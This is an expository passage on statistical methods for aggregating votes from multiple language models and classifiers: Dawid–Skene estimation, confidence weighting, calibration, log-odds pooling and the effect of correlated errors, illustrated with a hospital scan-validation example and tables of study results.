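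4. Grade the validators again, this time against probabilities. On a scan where A stands alone, it now counts as 36% right instead of simply wrong. Over all 1,000 scans, A's accuracy comes to 91.1%, B's to 83.1% and C's to 72.2%.

Steps 3 and 4 then repeat until the numbers stop changing. The first grades are too high for the weaker validators, because each validator's own vote helps to form the majority that it is graded against. Later rounds correct this. The estimated probability that A is right when the other two disagree with it rises from 36% to 44%, then 48%, and passes 50% in the fourth round. It settles at 67%, when the estimated accuracies match the true ones. The panel then follows A even when the other two disagree with it, and is right 95.0% of the time instead of 92.1%.

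This example uses a simplified version of the method, with one accuracy per validator. The full method estimates the base rate and, for each validator, a table of how often it gives each possible answer for a given true answer. With two possible answers, the table reduces to a sensitivity and a specificity. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the full method when models label the same items and may each have their own systematic bias.

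The alternating procedure is an example of expectation–maximization, or EM. Each round updates the estimated error rates so that the observed votes are at least as probable as before. Dawid and Skene call it "slow but sure", but it can stop at the wrong maximum of this probability. The mirror-image solution, in which A is right 5% of the time, fits the votes in the table equally well. Starting from the majority vote steers the procedure away from that solution.

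### Weights from pairwise agreement

Ai and colleagues offer two alternatives for panels of language models. Their Optimal Weight method uses the log-odds formula for several possible answers, which requires each model's accuracy. To estimate these accuracies without labels, they record how often each pair of models gives the same answer. Suppose two models have accuracies p and q, and there are K possible answers. If the models' errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong answers, the models agree at a rate of pq + (1−p)(1−q)/(K−1). The method then searches numerically for the accuracies that best reproduce the agreement rates of all pairs.

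Their other method, Inverse Surprising Popularity, reverses a rule designed for human crowds. The original rule picks the answer that is more popular than one would predict from the voters' answers. It suits questions on which most people share a misconception but a better-informed minority does not. Ai and colleagues prove that when models are independent and beat random guessing, this rule gives the correct answer a smaller expected lead than a majority vote does. Their version instead predicts the votes from the answers that the other models did not give, which makes the expected lead larger than under a majority vote.

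With two possible answers, the formulas reduce to weighting each vote by the model's average agreement rate with the rest of the panel, whereas the original rule weights votes by average disagreement. Suppose two models are always right and two guess at random. A perfect model agrees with the other perfect model 100% of the time and with each guessing model 50% of the time, for an average of 67%. A guessing model averages 50%. If both guessing models choose the wrong answer, the vote is tied. The new rule then picks the perfect models' answer, while a majority vote has to break the tie at random.

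These weights are too similar for one model in a panel of three to outvote the other two. In a simulation with four models at 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% accuracy, the rule was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 85.1% for a majority vote and 91.4% for ideal weights. No model could outvote the other three, so the entire gain over majority voting came from breaking ties.

Ai and colleagues then tested four models, including GPT-4o, on three real datasets. In UltraFeedback, the task is to pick the better of two chatbot answers. MMLU is a large set of exam questions with four options each. The third dataset comes from ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends health messages by phone to pregnant women and new mothers. The task there is to predict whether a woman will listen to the next message.

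| Accuracy (%) | Optimal Weight | Inverse Surprising Popularity | Dawid–Skene | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 73.7 | 73.3 | 73.1 | 72.2 | 73.1 |
| MMLU | 90.4 | 90.0 | 90.1 | 89.3 | 91.0 |
| ARMMAN | 85.8 | 85.8 | 85.5 | 85.2 | 85.3 |

All the methods beat a majority vote, but by small margins, and on MMLU the best single model beat every combination. Ai and colleagues regard that last comparison as unfair because nobody can identify the best model without labels, but it still helps show whether the models erred independently. If they had, the weighted panel would have beaten its best member, because no model was nearly strong enough to outweigh the other three together. In the simulation, a weaker panel answering four-option questions reached 94.9% accuracy with ideal weights. The real panel reached only 90.4%, which suggests that its members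 often missed the same questions.

Optimal Weight beat a majority vote in 47 of 48 comparisons, across all 16 combinations of stronger and weaker models on the three datasets. It is less dependable when most of the panel is weak. On one such panel for ARMMAN, it was 84.3% accurate with accuracies fitted to the models' agreement rates. With Ai and colleagues' other way of estimating accuracy, which grades the models against the answers from Inverse Surprising Popularity, it was only 68.5% accurate, below the 70.1% of a majority vote. A user without labels would not know which estimate to use.

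The estimated accuracies are also too high. When Rozza and colleagues ran both versions on nine other models, the estimates ranked the models nearly correctly but exceeded their true accuracies by an average of 14 and 10 percentage points. Differences in question difficulty alone could cause this overestimation. Ai and colleagues describe two models that always answer the easy 70% of questions correctly and flip coins on the rest. Each is 85% accurate and they agree 85% of the time, but the agreement formula would imply an accuracy of 92%.

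### Nine small models without labels

Rozza and colleagues tested how much accuracy a panel loses when it has no labels. They used nine language models with at most 3 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models, and 1,560 questions on general knowledge, science, common sense and arithmetic. They estimated the weights on half of the questions with the single-accuracy version of Dawid–Skene, then tested the weights on the other half. They repeated this for ten random splits.

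Each model also answered every question eight times with some randomness. A model that chose B five times and C three times could give five eighths of its vote to B and three eighths to C.

| What each model contributes | Equal weights | Weights without labels | Weights from labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 63.0% | 72.3% | 73.0% |
| Its most frequent answer out of eight | 63.1% | 74.7% | 73.4% |
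| The full distribution of its eight answers | 71.4% | 76.9% | 76.2% |

Keeping the distributions raised accuracy by 8.4 points over a plain majority vote, and weighting the models added another 5.5. Reducing each model's eight answers to the most frequent one gave almost no gain at equal weights (middle row), so the first gain came from keeping the distributions rather than from collecting more answers. A split such as five to three shows how strongly a model favours its answer, which a single vote does not record.

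Weights estimated without labels did about as well as weights based on measured accuracy. They did about 0.6 points better, but that difference could easily be due to chance, since its 95% interval, which accounts for refitting the weights, runs from −0.6 to +2.0.

This panel was unusually well suited to weighting because its members' accuracy ranged from 24% to 75%. Because of that spread, a plain majority vote scored twelve points below the best model. The weighted panel beat that model by 2.0 points, mostly because of the arithmetic questions, where the best model overall was mediocre and others were stronger. On the science and common-sense questions, which made up three quarters of the test, the weighted panel only matched the best model.

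Rozza and colleagues also extended the method to allow for shared wrong answers. The extension assumes that each question may have a "lure", a wrong answer that attracts several models at once, and estimates how susceptible each model is. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer over ten percentage points more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Yet the extension left accuracy essentially unchanged with single answers and lowered it by 0.4 to 0.6 points with full distributions. Neither the lure nor the true answer can be observed, and votes alone may not be enough to tell them apart.

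### Why the confidence was useless

The weighted panel was right 76.9% of the time, but the average probability it assigned to its chosen answer was 99.1%. With an average that high, at most 9% of its answers could have had a probability below 90%. A hospital that escalated only those cases to experts would miss most of the errors. Even if every escalated case were an error, at least 14% of all cases would be errors that no expert checked.

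A rule can pick good answers and still produce overconfident probabilities, because its choice depends only on which score is highest. Multiplying all the scores by eight leaves the winner unchanged but makes the probabilities far more extreme. If a model is right 75% of the time, its answer has odds of 3 to 1. If the model repeats that answer eight times and the rule counts each repetition as independent evidence, the odds become 3⁸, or 6,561 to 1. The stated probability is then 99.98%, although the answer is still right only 75% of the time.

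When Rozza and colleagues counted the eight answers as a single piece of evidence, the average confidence fell to 91.7%, still about 15 points too high. Shared errors probably explain much of the remaining overconfidence, because nine models that tend to make the same mistakes do not provide nine independent pieces of evidence.

With the single count, the procedure also failed on 58 of the 84 possible panels of three models. It settled on a solution that treated every model as worse than guessing, and average accuracy on those panels fell to 15.8%. Counting every answer separately prevented this on all the panels tested from the standard starting point. Checking how often a panel's results agree with the most popular answer, which requires no labels, would have caught most of the failures. In a test on one of the ten splits, the failed panels agreed with the most popular answer on only 17%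 of questions, compared with 67% for the others.

### Three models on accounting rules

Small panels are a problem for the full Dawid–Skene method too. In *IFRS Compliance Verification* (Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged about 20,000 pairs. Each pair matched an international accounting rule with a passage from a company's financial statements, and the models could answer "complied", "not complied" or "not applicable". They disagreed on 8,839 pairs, and human analysts labelled all but two of these.

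The scores below are weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For each of the three answers, F1 combines the share of the times it was given that were correct with the share of its true instances that were found. Weighted F1 averages the three scores, weighting each by how common that answer is.

| Method | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 0.095 |
| Majority vote | 0.671 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.671 |
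| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 0.713 |
| MACE, the best method without labels | 0.722 |
| Classifier trained on human labels, using only the models' outputs | 0.727 |
| Classifier trained on human labels, also using the text | 0.817 |

GPT-4.1 answered "not complied" on 95.5% of the disputed pairs, which made the majority vote perform worse than the best single model. Dawid–Skene should in theory have detected such a strong bias. Akasukpe and colleagues argue that three models provide too little information to estimate a table of nine rates for each, so the method reverted to the majority vote. They attribute MACE's success to its single reliability figure per model. That cannot be the whole explanation, because a version of Dawid–Skene that also uses a single accuracy figure per model reached only 0.679. MACE also assumes that an unreliable validator falls back on habitual answers, which describes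 GPT-4.1's behaviour well.

Human labels alone seem to account for little of the gap between 0.722 and 0.817. In the row between them, a classifier trained on the labels but given only the models' outputs did barely better than MACE. Nearly all of the improvement came from also giving it the text of the rule and the passage, so which model to rely on apparently depends on the case. A fixed weight per model cannot capture that, even if it is measured accurately.

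These scores cover only pairs on which the models disagreed. No human checked the other 11,161 pairs, so the scores leave out both unanimous errors and the easy cases that every method would get right. The human labels are also uncertain. All three analysts labelled a sample of the disputed pairs, and any two of them agreed only about 66% of the time. A single analyst labelled most of the rest.

### When near-copies take over

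Every method in this section treats agreement as a sign of accuracy. That inference fails when validators agree for another reason, such as training on the same data. Suppose each scan has two possible answers, and each is correct equally often. Three validators are near-copies that share an underlying answer, which is right 65% of the time, and each departs from it at random on 2% of scans. A fourth validator errs independently of them and is right 90% of the time.

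| | True accuracy | Accuracy estimated from agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Each near-copy | 64% | 98% |
| Independent validator | 90% | 62% |

The near-copies agree with one another on 96% of scans but with the independent validator on only 62%. Dawid–Skene therefore treats their shared answer as correct and counts the independent validator's disagreements as errors. With these estimates, the panel is right 65% of the time. If the log-odds weights were based on the true accuracies, the independent validator would decide every case and the panel would be right 90% of the time.

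The method's probabilities are even worse. When the three near-copies agree and the independent validator dissents, the method assigns the near-copies' answer a probability above 99.99%, but that answer is right 17% of the time.

More unlabelled scans would not correct the estimates. The near-copies' votes are independent once their shared answer is fixed, so the votes fit the wrong estimates perfectly. The method finds a hidden answer that explains the votes, but the votes cannot show whether that answer is true. *AGORA* (2026), which presents another method for weighting language models without labels, acknowledges the same limit. Its combined scores inherit any bias that all the models share, so it advises against replacing human evaluation in high-stakes settings.

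A plain majority vote would do equally badly on this panel, because the near-copies outnumber the fourth validator. On other panels, estimated weights can be worse than no weights. Suppose a panel has the same three near-copies plus four independent validators that are each 70% accurate. A majority vote is right about 73% of the time. Dawid–Skene, starting from that majority, gives the near-copies so much weight that they decide every case, and accuracy falls to 65%.

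Real panels may be less extreme. The methods of Ai and colleagues still beat a majority vote on panels of four models drawn from only two families. But each family contributed one strong and one weak model, and these are unlikely to be near-copies. Some methods explicitly model the dependence between validators, such as the one in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026).

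Having an expert label a few cases can reveal the problem. In the four-validator example, the independent validator is right on 83% of the scans where it disagrees with the near-copies' shared answer. An expert who checked 20 of those scans would find it right on about 17, which is hard to reconcile with estimated accuracies of 62% for the independent validator and 98% for the near-copies.

Human labels can also provide the initial estimates. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applies Dawid–Skene to only two language models, too few to estimate their accuracies from agreement alone, and sets the initial error rates from 400 human labels. Such labels should come from a random sample of all cases. Akasukpe and colleagues held some human labels fixed in a related procedure that adjusts each model's confidence, but all of those labels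 came from disputed cases. The score stayed at about 0.67 with up to 1,000 labels but fell to 0.513 with 5,000, because the procedure adapted to the hardest cases.

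## Weighting votes by confidence

A validator's track record gives its average accuracy. If a hospital knows only that a validator is right on 80% of scans, it gives that validator's vote the same weight on a blurred scan as on a sharp one. The validator can also supply a confidence figure with each vote, which can reflect the particular scan.

Suppose three independent validators are each right 80% of the time, and the two answers are equally likely. Half of the scans are easy for each validator, which is right on 95% of those and 65% of the rest. Whether a scan is easy for one validator is independent of whether it is easy for the others. An equal vote is right 89.6% of the time, as in the earlier panel. If each vote's weight depends on whether the scan is easy for that validator, the panel is right 93.2% of the time. The gain comes entirely from scans that are easy for one validator and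 hard for the other two. On those scans, the first validator's answer should win even when the other two disagree with it, but an equal vote lets them outvote it.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

Most classifiers compute a score for each possible answer. A standard formula, softmax, converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 100% by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Scores of 3 for "bleeding" and 1 for "clear" become 88% and 12%. In a language model, the scores are for the words or letters that stand for the answers, and users of many commercial models cannot see these scores.

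Another source of confidence is agreement across repeated answers from the same language model. If eight out of ten answers are "bleeding", the confidence is 80%. This works without access to the model's scores, but it takes ten times as much compute as a single answer.

The easiest way to get a model's confidence is to ask it for a number. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with class probabilities for 30 models on eight classification tasks. Across individual questions, the correlation between the two averaged only 0.135, where 1 would be perfect. Many models gave nearly every answer a high score, so the scores did little to distinguish one case from another. Adding praise, criticism or irrelevant text to the prompt raised the stated confidence and weakened its link to the class probabilities.

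### Calibration

A validator is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the votes it casts with 90% confidence, 90% should be correct.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). After cases are grouped into bins by confidence, ECE is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of cases in the bin. Suppose a validator reports 95% confidence on 80 scans and is right on 68 (85%), then reports 60% on another 20 and is right on 11 (55%). The gaps are 10 and 5 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9 percentage points.

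Language models that judge other models' answers can be far worse than that. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Tian, Han and colleagues had 14 models pick the better of two answers in 350 pairs, each with one objectively correct answer. GPT-4.1 was right on about 63% of the pairs. Its calibration error was 26 points for stated confidence, 35 for agreement across ten samples and 34 for class probabilities, so switching to another source of confidence scores would not have solved the problem. The results for the weakest models are harder to interpret. Mistral-Nemo was right on only about 20% of pairs, when guessing would get 50%, so overconfidence may not be the only reason for its error of up to 74 points.

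Temperature scaling is a simple way to correct a validator's reported confidence. It divides the validator's log-odds by a constant T, chosen to make the true answers in a set of labelled cases as probable as possible. If a validator reports 99% on cases where it is right 80% of the time, T should be about 3.3. The same T turns a report of 90% into 66% and one of 60% into 53%. Temperature scaling never changes which answer a validator rates more likely or which cases get its highest confidence. If a validator's confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, temperature scaling can only move its reports closer to 50%.

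Each validator needs its own confidence correction. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) used the Gemma-3 family of models to fit a formula that combines several confidence signals into one figure, then applied it to the Olmo-3 family. The calibration error was 34 points, compared with 10 for a formula fitted on Olmo-3.

### From confidence to a vote

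A calibrated confidence c is the probability that the vote is right, so it can replace the accuracy p in the log-odds formula, giving the vote a weight of log[c/(1−c)]. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* (Meyen, Sigg and colleagues, 2021) describes this as the theoretically optimal way to combine people's votes if their confidence ratings are independent and accurate.

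A validator that reports 99% confidence but is right 80% of the time gets a weight of 4.60 instead of 1.39, more than three times what it should be. Suppose it sits on a panel with two calibrated validators that each report 90% and have a weight of 2.20. It outweighs the two combined, 4.60 to 4.39, so it decides every case and the panel is right 80% of the time. With the correct weight, the panel would be right 95.4% of the time. When the two better validators both disagree with the overconfident validator, the overconfident validator is right only about 5% of the time.

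If overconfidence inflates every validator's log-odds by the same factor, the same side still wins the vote. But the overconfidence distorts the posterior and any decision that depends on a cut-off, such as whether to send the case for human review.

The formula also assumes that the two answers were equally likely at the outset. Among outpatients, 95% of scans are clear, so a validator's 95% probability of "clear" may reflect only that base rate. When confidence figures already include the base rate, the hospital should subtract the prior log-odds from each before adding them to the score, so that the base rate counts only once. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) gives the formula for two sources. If two independent validators each raise an outpatient's probability of bleeding from 5% to 30%, the combined probability is 78%. Adding their log-odds without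 the correction gives 16%.

### Averaging or adding

Many systems instead average the validators' probabilities, which statisticians call the linear pool. The logarithmic pool averages their log-odds. Unlike either average, adding log-odds, as above, makes the panel more confident than any of its members when they agree. The table applies the three rules to a scan on which two validators each put the probability of bleeding at 80% and the third validator's probability varies. The base rate is 50%.

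| Third validator's probability of bleeding | Average of probabilities | Average of log-odds | Sum of log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 98.5% |
| 10% | 57% | 55% | 64% |
| 0.1% | 53% | 20% | 1.6% |

The rules differ most in how they treat extreme probabilities. When the third validator's report moves from 10% to 0.1%, the linear pool falls by about three points, while the sum of log-odds falls from 64% to 1.6%. The larger drop is right if the validator has decisive evidence and can reliably distinguish a probability of 10% from one of 0.1%. If it merely tends to give extreme figures, its report overrides two sound votes. The logarithmic pool is also sensitive to extremes. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives the example of pooling 0.1% with 50%, which yields about 3%, compared with 25% under the linear pool. Under both log-odds rules, a report of exactly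 0% makes the result 0%, unless another validator reports 100%, in which case neither rule gives a result.

The logarithmic pool also works with more than two answers. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) pools one forecast of 60%, 36% and 4% with another of 75%, 5% and 20%. As odds, these are 15:9:1 and 15:1:4. Multiplying the two numbers for each answer and taking square roots gives 15:3:2, or 75%, 15% and 10%. The linear pool gives 67.5%, 20.5% and 12%. The second and third answers get less probability from the logarithmic pool because each has substantial support from only one forecast.

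Each rule is correct under different assumptions about the validators' reports. Tammet and colleagues show that averaging probabilities is right when only one of the reports applies and nobody knows which. Their example is a question about "Cambridge", which could mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. Adding log-odds is right when the validators have independent evidence about the same case. Averaging log-odds is right when they all have the same evidence, since repeated evidence should not raise confidence. It is also right for two validators with independent evidence if each reports twice the log-odds that its evidence justifies.

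They then simulated pairs of reports and measured the extra log loss from using the wrong rule. The figures below are in bits per case, and this penalty grows as the reported probability moves away from the correct one.

| How the two reports arise | Average of probabilities | Average of log-odds | Sum of log-odds | Always reporting 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only one of them applies | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 | 0.060 |
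| Independent evidence | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 | 0.415 |
| Each doubles its log-odds | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 | 0.382 |

When only one of the reports applied, adding log-odds did worse than ignoring both. Averaging log-odds was never the worst of the three rules, so it is a reasonable choice when nobody knows how much the validators' evidence overlaps. Measuring only accuracy would have hidden these differences, because with two validators all three rules make "bleeding" the more likely answer exactly when the two probabilities add up to more than 100%.

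The last two rules differ only in how they scale the total log-odds. For a panel of n validators, averaging multiplies the total by 1/n, and adding multiplies it by 1. The hospital can use labelled cases to fit a multiplier between these two values. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) did this for debates between two language models, where adding log-odds counted shared evidence twice, and found that a fitted discount was enough to reduce the resulting miscalibration. *Investigating the impact of background noise on collaborative decision-making* uses a similar multiplier to model how groups of people combine their confidence.

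Averaging the probabilities of calibrated, independent validators (a linear pool) gives an underconfident result, because the average can't be more confident than the most confident validator, even when they all agree. If the validators are overconfident, their overconfidence partly cancels the underconfidence that averaging introduces. *Forecast combinations* (2022) lists the number of members, how much they disagree, and their overconfidence among the factors that affect a linear pool's calibration.

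### Tests of confidence-weighted voting

Most of the recent tests combine repeated answers from a single language model. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (April 2026), Wang, Zuo and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model in three ways. The first version earned rewards only for correct answers. The second also earned rewards for stating confidence that matched its correctness. For the third, the reward grew with the gap in confidence between good and bad partial solutions. A small added network estimated confidence for the first and third versions from the model's internal activity.

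In August, Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question from GPT-4.1 nano on their eight tasks. In one condition, the model described its confidence in words, and "very confident", "moderately confident" and "uncertain" counted as 3, 2 and 1. In another, it gave a score from 0 to 10. In *Believe Your Model*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drew 128 answers per question from each of two reasoning models and measured confidence using the probabilities of the generated words. Tian and colleagues instead combined the votes of different models.

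| What the panel combined | Accuracy with equal votes | Accuracy with confidence weights |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers, model rewarded for correctness only | 71.9% | 72.3% |
| Repeated answers, model also rewarded for accurate stated confidence | 68.3% | 67.5% |
| Repeated answers, model also rewarded for a confidence gap | 73.3% | 74.8% |
| GPT-4.1 nano, confidence in words | 73.1% | 75.3% |
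| GPT-4.1 nano, confidence as a number | 73.1% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, word probabilities | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, word probabilities | 73.9% | 74.1% |
| Different models judging pairs of answers | 80.0% | 80.0% |

The largest gain, 5.2 points, came from numerical scores in a test that Zhang and colleagues call an illustration. The test used one small model, and the answers in the equal vote came from a prompt that did not ask about confidence, so the weights may not explain the whole gain. Numerical scores probably worked better than words because they varied more.

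In the April study, the better-calibrated models gained more. The version trained to widen the confidence gap had a calibration error of 9 points on the mathematics tests and gained 1.5 points. The one rewarded only for correctness had an error of 13 points and gained 0.4, and the one that stated its confidence had an error of 19 points and lost 0.8. But three models are too few to show that calibration made the difference, especially since the best-calibrated one had also learned to separate good solutions from bad ones.

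All of these tests added up raw confidence figures instead of converting them to log-odds, which helps explain why weighting changed so little. On a panel of three that answers yes or no, raw confidence can never overturn a majority. Each validator has at least 50% confidence in its answer, so the two in the majority total at least 100%, and the third cannot exceed that. In the example with easy and hard scans, weights of 0.95 and 0.65 would leave accuracy at 89.6%, while the log-odds of those figures would raise it to 93.2%. Raw confidence also has little effect on larger panels. If 16 votes on a yes-or-no question have weights between 8 and 10, seven votes at 10 still lose to nine at 8, so the weights can only break ties. Log-odds would have had more influence, but they could also have done more damage if the confidence figures were as inflated as those of Tian and colleagues' judges.

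Discarding the least confident answers goes further than weighting them, because it sets their weights to zero. When Yang and colleagues kept only the more confident half of the answers before the weighted vote, accuracy rose to 74.8% for DeepSeek and 75.2% for Qwen. A method that modeled the confidence scores as two overlapping groups and kept the answers in the higher-confidence group reached 76.6% and 75.8%, respectively.

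The most discouraging result for weighting comes from Althoubi, who tested seven weighting methods on eight models and five benchmarks, with eight answers per question. None of the 280 combinations significantly beat an equal vote after a correction for the number of comparisons. Weighted and equal votes gave the same result 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. Weighting therefore raised accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points on average, roughly what Yang and colleagues found for weighting alone. Establishing such a small gain for any single combination would take far more questions.

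Weighting by confidence can also fail in a way that is hard to foresee. For Qwen3-8B, one of the models in Althoubi's study, a high probability for the answer's words indicated a correct answer when step-by-step reasoning was off, but an error when it was on. A hospital that changed this setting would have to reverse how it weights that probability.

### Calibration and ranking

Well-calibrated confidence scores can still be useless for weighting votes. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) describe a model that gets 95% of its answers right on easy questions and 5% on hard ones. If it always reports 95% confidence on easy questions and 5% on hard ones, it is perfectly calibrated, but all its answers to any one question carry the same weight, so a weighted vote gives the same result as an equal one.

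They therefore measured how often a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong answer to the same question. Across nine models and four datasets, this rate predicted which kind of confidence would help most. The last column shows how many fewer answers a weighted vote needed to match the accuracy of an equal vote.

| Source of confidence | Calibration error after temperature scaling | Right answer ranked above wrong one | Answers saved |
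|---|---|---|---|
| Model states 0 or 1 | 0.5 points | 52.2% | 10% |
| Model states a number from 0 to 100 | 4.6 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Probability of the generated text | 9.0 | 59.0% | 31% |
| Probability the model gives to "1" when asked to rate its answer 0 or 1 | 3.0 | 62.3% | 46% |

The best-calibrated source of confidence scores helped least, and it ranked answers barely better than chance. Even the most helpful source raised accuracy by only about 1% relative to an equal vote when both methods used ten answers, so the main benefit was lower cost.

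Weighted voting chooses between answers to the same case, so confidence scores must above all rank those answers correctly. Correct ranking is nearly enough when one model answers repeatedly. A panel of different validators also needs calibration, since otherwise a validator that reports 90% may be right less often than one that reports 70%. But a calibrated validator that reports 80% on every scan always gets a weight of 1.39, the same weight its track record would give it. Confidence improves on the track record only when it rises and falls with the validator's chance of being right. The validators must also differ in which scans they find hard. If a blurred scan lowers everyone's confidence equally, the weights stay equal and the same side wins, although the lower posterior may still show that the case needs human review.

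### When the most confident member is wrong

Choosing the more confident answer can reduce accuracy on questions that most people get wrong. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, the psychologist Asher Koriat (2012) paired people who had answered separately and took the more confident person's answer. This worked well on questions that most people got right. On questions that most people got wrong, the more confident person was usually wrong and the less confident person's answer would have been better, because people were more confident in the popular answer, whether or not it was correct.

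The same could happen with scans if a speck of calcium looks like blood to most classifiers. The classifier that detects the speck most clearly may then be the most confident that the patient is bleeding. Temperature scaling would not help, because it adjusts every 95% confidence score in the same way, and only a small minority of those scores come from such scans.

Agreement across samples has this weakness too, because a model can repeat the same mistake. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that agreement predicted correctness only weakly. On one set of difficult science questions, when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed on an answer, that answer was wrong 48% of the time. Reasoning may make this worse. Althoubi compared two models with reasoning on and off, and in all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on.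 For the smaller model on a similar set of science questions, the probability of a match rose from 65% to 77%.

### Combining confidence with the track record

A hospital can use both sources by fitting one formula per validator on labelled cases:

weight = a + b × log[c/(1−c)]

If b is near zero, the validator's confidence carries no information, and a becomes its log-odds weight from the track record. If a is 0 and b is 1, its confidence needs no correction. Temperature scaling fixes a at 0 and sets b to 1/T. A negative b means that the validator is less likely to be right when its confidence is higher. The formula already includes the validator's accuracy, so multiplying the result by a track-record weight would count the record twice. When one answer is rarer, the formula should predict the log-odds of bleeding from the validator's reported probability of bleeding. The hospital then subtracts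 the prior log-odds of bleeding among the labelled scans.

With few labelled cases, a correction with a single number is safer. *MARGIN* (2026) multiplies each model's confidence by a calibration factor before the vote. Rozza and colleagues instead split each validator's log-odds weight between the answers its samples gave. On a yes-or-no question, a validator that has been right 80% of the time contributes its full weight of 1.39 if all eight samples agree, but only a net 0.35 if they split five to three. Its contribution can never exceed the weight set by its record.

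Confidence can also be one of several inputs to a trained combiner. Kallem (2026), in *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, trained one for three small language models, with inputs that included stated confidence, measured accuracy and the similarity of the answers. It beat a majority vote by 8.1 points on 800 test questions. The inputs that measured agreement between answers had the most influence, so confidence may account for little of the gain.

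Extreme confidence values need a cap. *CATWAY* (2026), a method for robots' decisions, raises any class probability below 0.01% to that level before fitting a temperature. Without further correction, this still allows a weight of 9.2, as much as six or seven votes from validators that are 80% accurate. A hospital can set a tighter cap using its own labelled cases. If a validator has been right on all 50 scans where it was most confident, the shrinkage rule from the track-record formula, with α and β set to 1, gives a weight of log 51, or 3.93. This corresponds to 98% confidence, and the hospital has little basis for trusting the validator more than that. Confidence measured by agreement between samples also needs a limit, because ten matching samples out of ten would otherwise count as 100%. *CATWAY* adds a small number to the count for each possible answer. With four possible answers and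 one half added to each count, ten out of ten becomes 10.5/12, or 87.5%.

The hospital should then compare the weighted vote with an equal vote, and with weights from track records alone, on labelled cases not used in the fitting. Small gains will be hard to confirm. If two rules differ as rarely as in Althoubi's tests, they will disagree on about 15 of 1,000 labelled scans, and a rule that wins 56% of those disagreements would be expected to win by about eight to seven. Unless the weighted vote wins clearly, the simpler rule is the better choice, because it has fewer settings that can go out of date. The test should also check the posterior's calibration, because counting correct decisions would not reveal overconfidence like that of Rozza and colleagues' panel.

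## What correlated errors do to a vote

The weighting rules described so far mostly treat each vote as separate evidence. If validators make the same mistakes, the second vote for an answer adds less than the first, and a score that counts both in full is too extreme.

### Error correlation and the effective number of votes

Suppose two validators each err on 200 of 1,000 scans. If their errors are independent, both err on about 40 scans, which is 20% of 200. If they always err together, both err on all 200. Error correlation, written ρ, measures where the actual overlap falls between these two numbers. With 88 shared errors, ρ is (88 − 40)/(200 − 40), or 0.3. This is the ordinary correlation coefficient, with each error coded as 1 and each correct answer as 0.

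The same 1s and 0s show how much a correlated panel is worth. Their average on a scan is the share of the panel that errs, and the less this share varies from scan to scan, the more the votes have averaged out individual mistakes. If a single validator's record has variance v, the average of k records has variance

[k × v + k(k−1) × ρv] / k² = v × [1 + (k−1)ρ] / k.

The first term in the brackets comes from the validators' own variances and the second from the k(k−1) ways in which one validator's errors can move with another's. For n independent validators, the variance would be v/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

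n = k / [1 + (k−1)ρ]

The formula comes from survey statistics. People from the same household or street tend to give similar answers, so a thousand interviews may provide only as much information as a few hundred independent ones. As k grows, n approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it.

| Error correlation | 3 validators | 9 validators | 32 validators | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.8 | 10 |
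| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 |

### A panel with a shared signal

In a simple model of voting with correlated errors, each validator is 80% accurate. On 30% of scans, all validators follow the same signal, such as a bright speck that looks like blood, and that signal is also right 80% of the time. On the other 70%, they err independently. Any two validators then both err on 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 4% = 8.8% of scans, so the error correlation is 0.3.

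In the 30% of cases where the panel follows the signal, it is right 80% of the time, regardless of its size. In the other 70%, a large enough panel is almost always right. Majority accuracy therefore cannot exceed 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 100% = 94%.

| Validators | Majority right | Unanimous verdict wrong | Unanimous verdict wrong if independent | Split verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86.7% | 9.9% | 1.5% | 20% |
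| 5 | 89.9% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 8.6% |
| 9 | 92.6% | 15.2% | 0.0004% | 2.3% |
| Very many | 94% | 20% | 0% | 0% |

The figures for independent validators follow from Bayes' rule. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the general formula: a majority that leads by d votes is right with probability 1/(1 + ((1−p)/p)^d), where p is each voter's accuracy.

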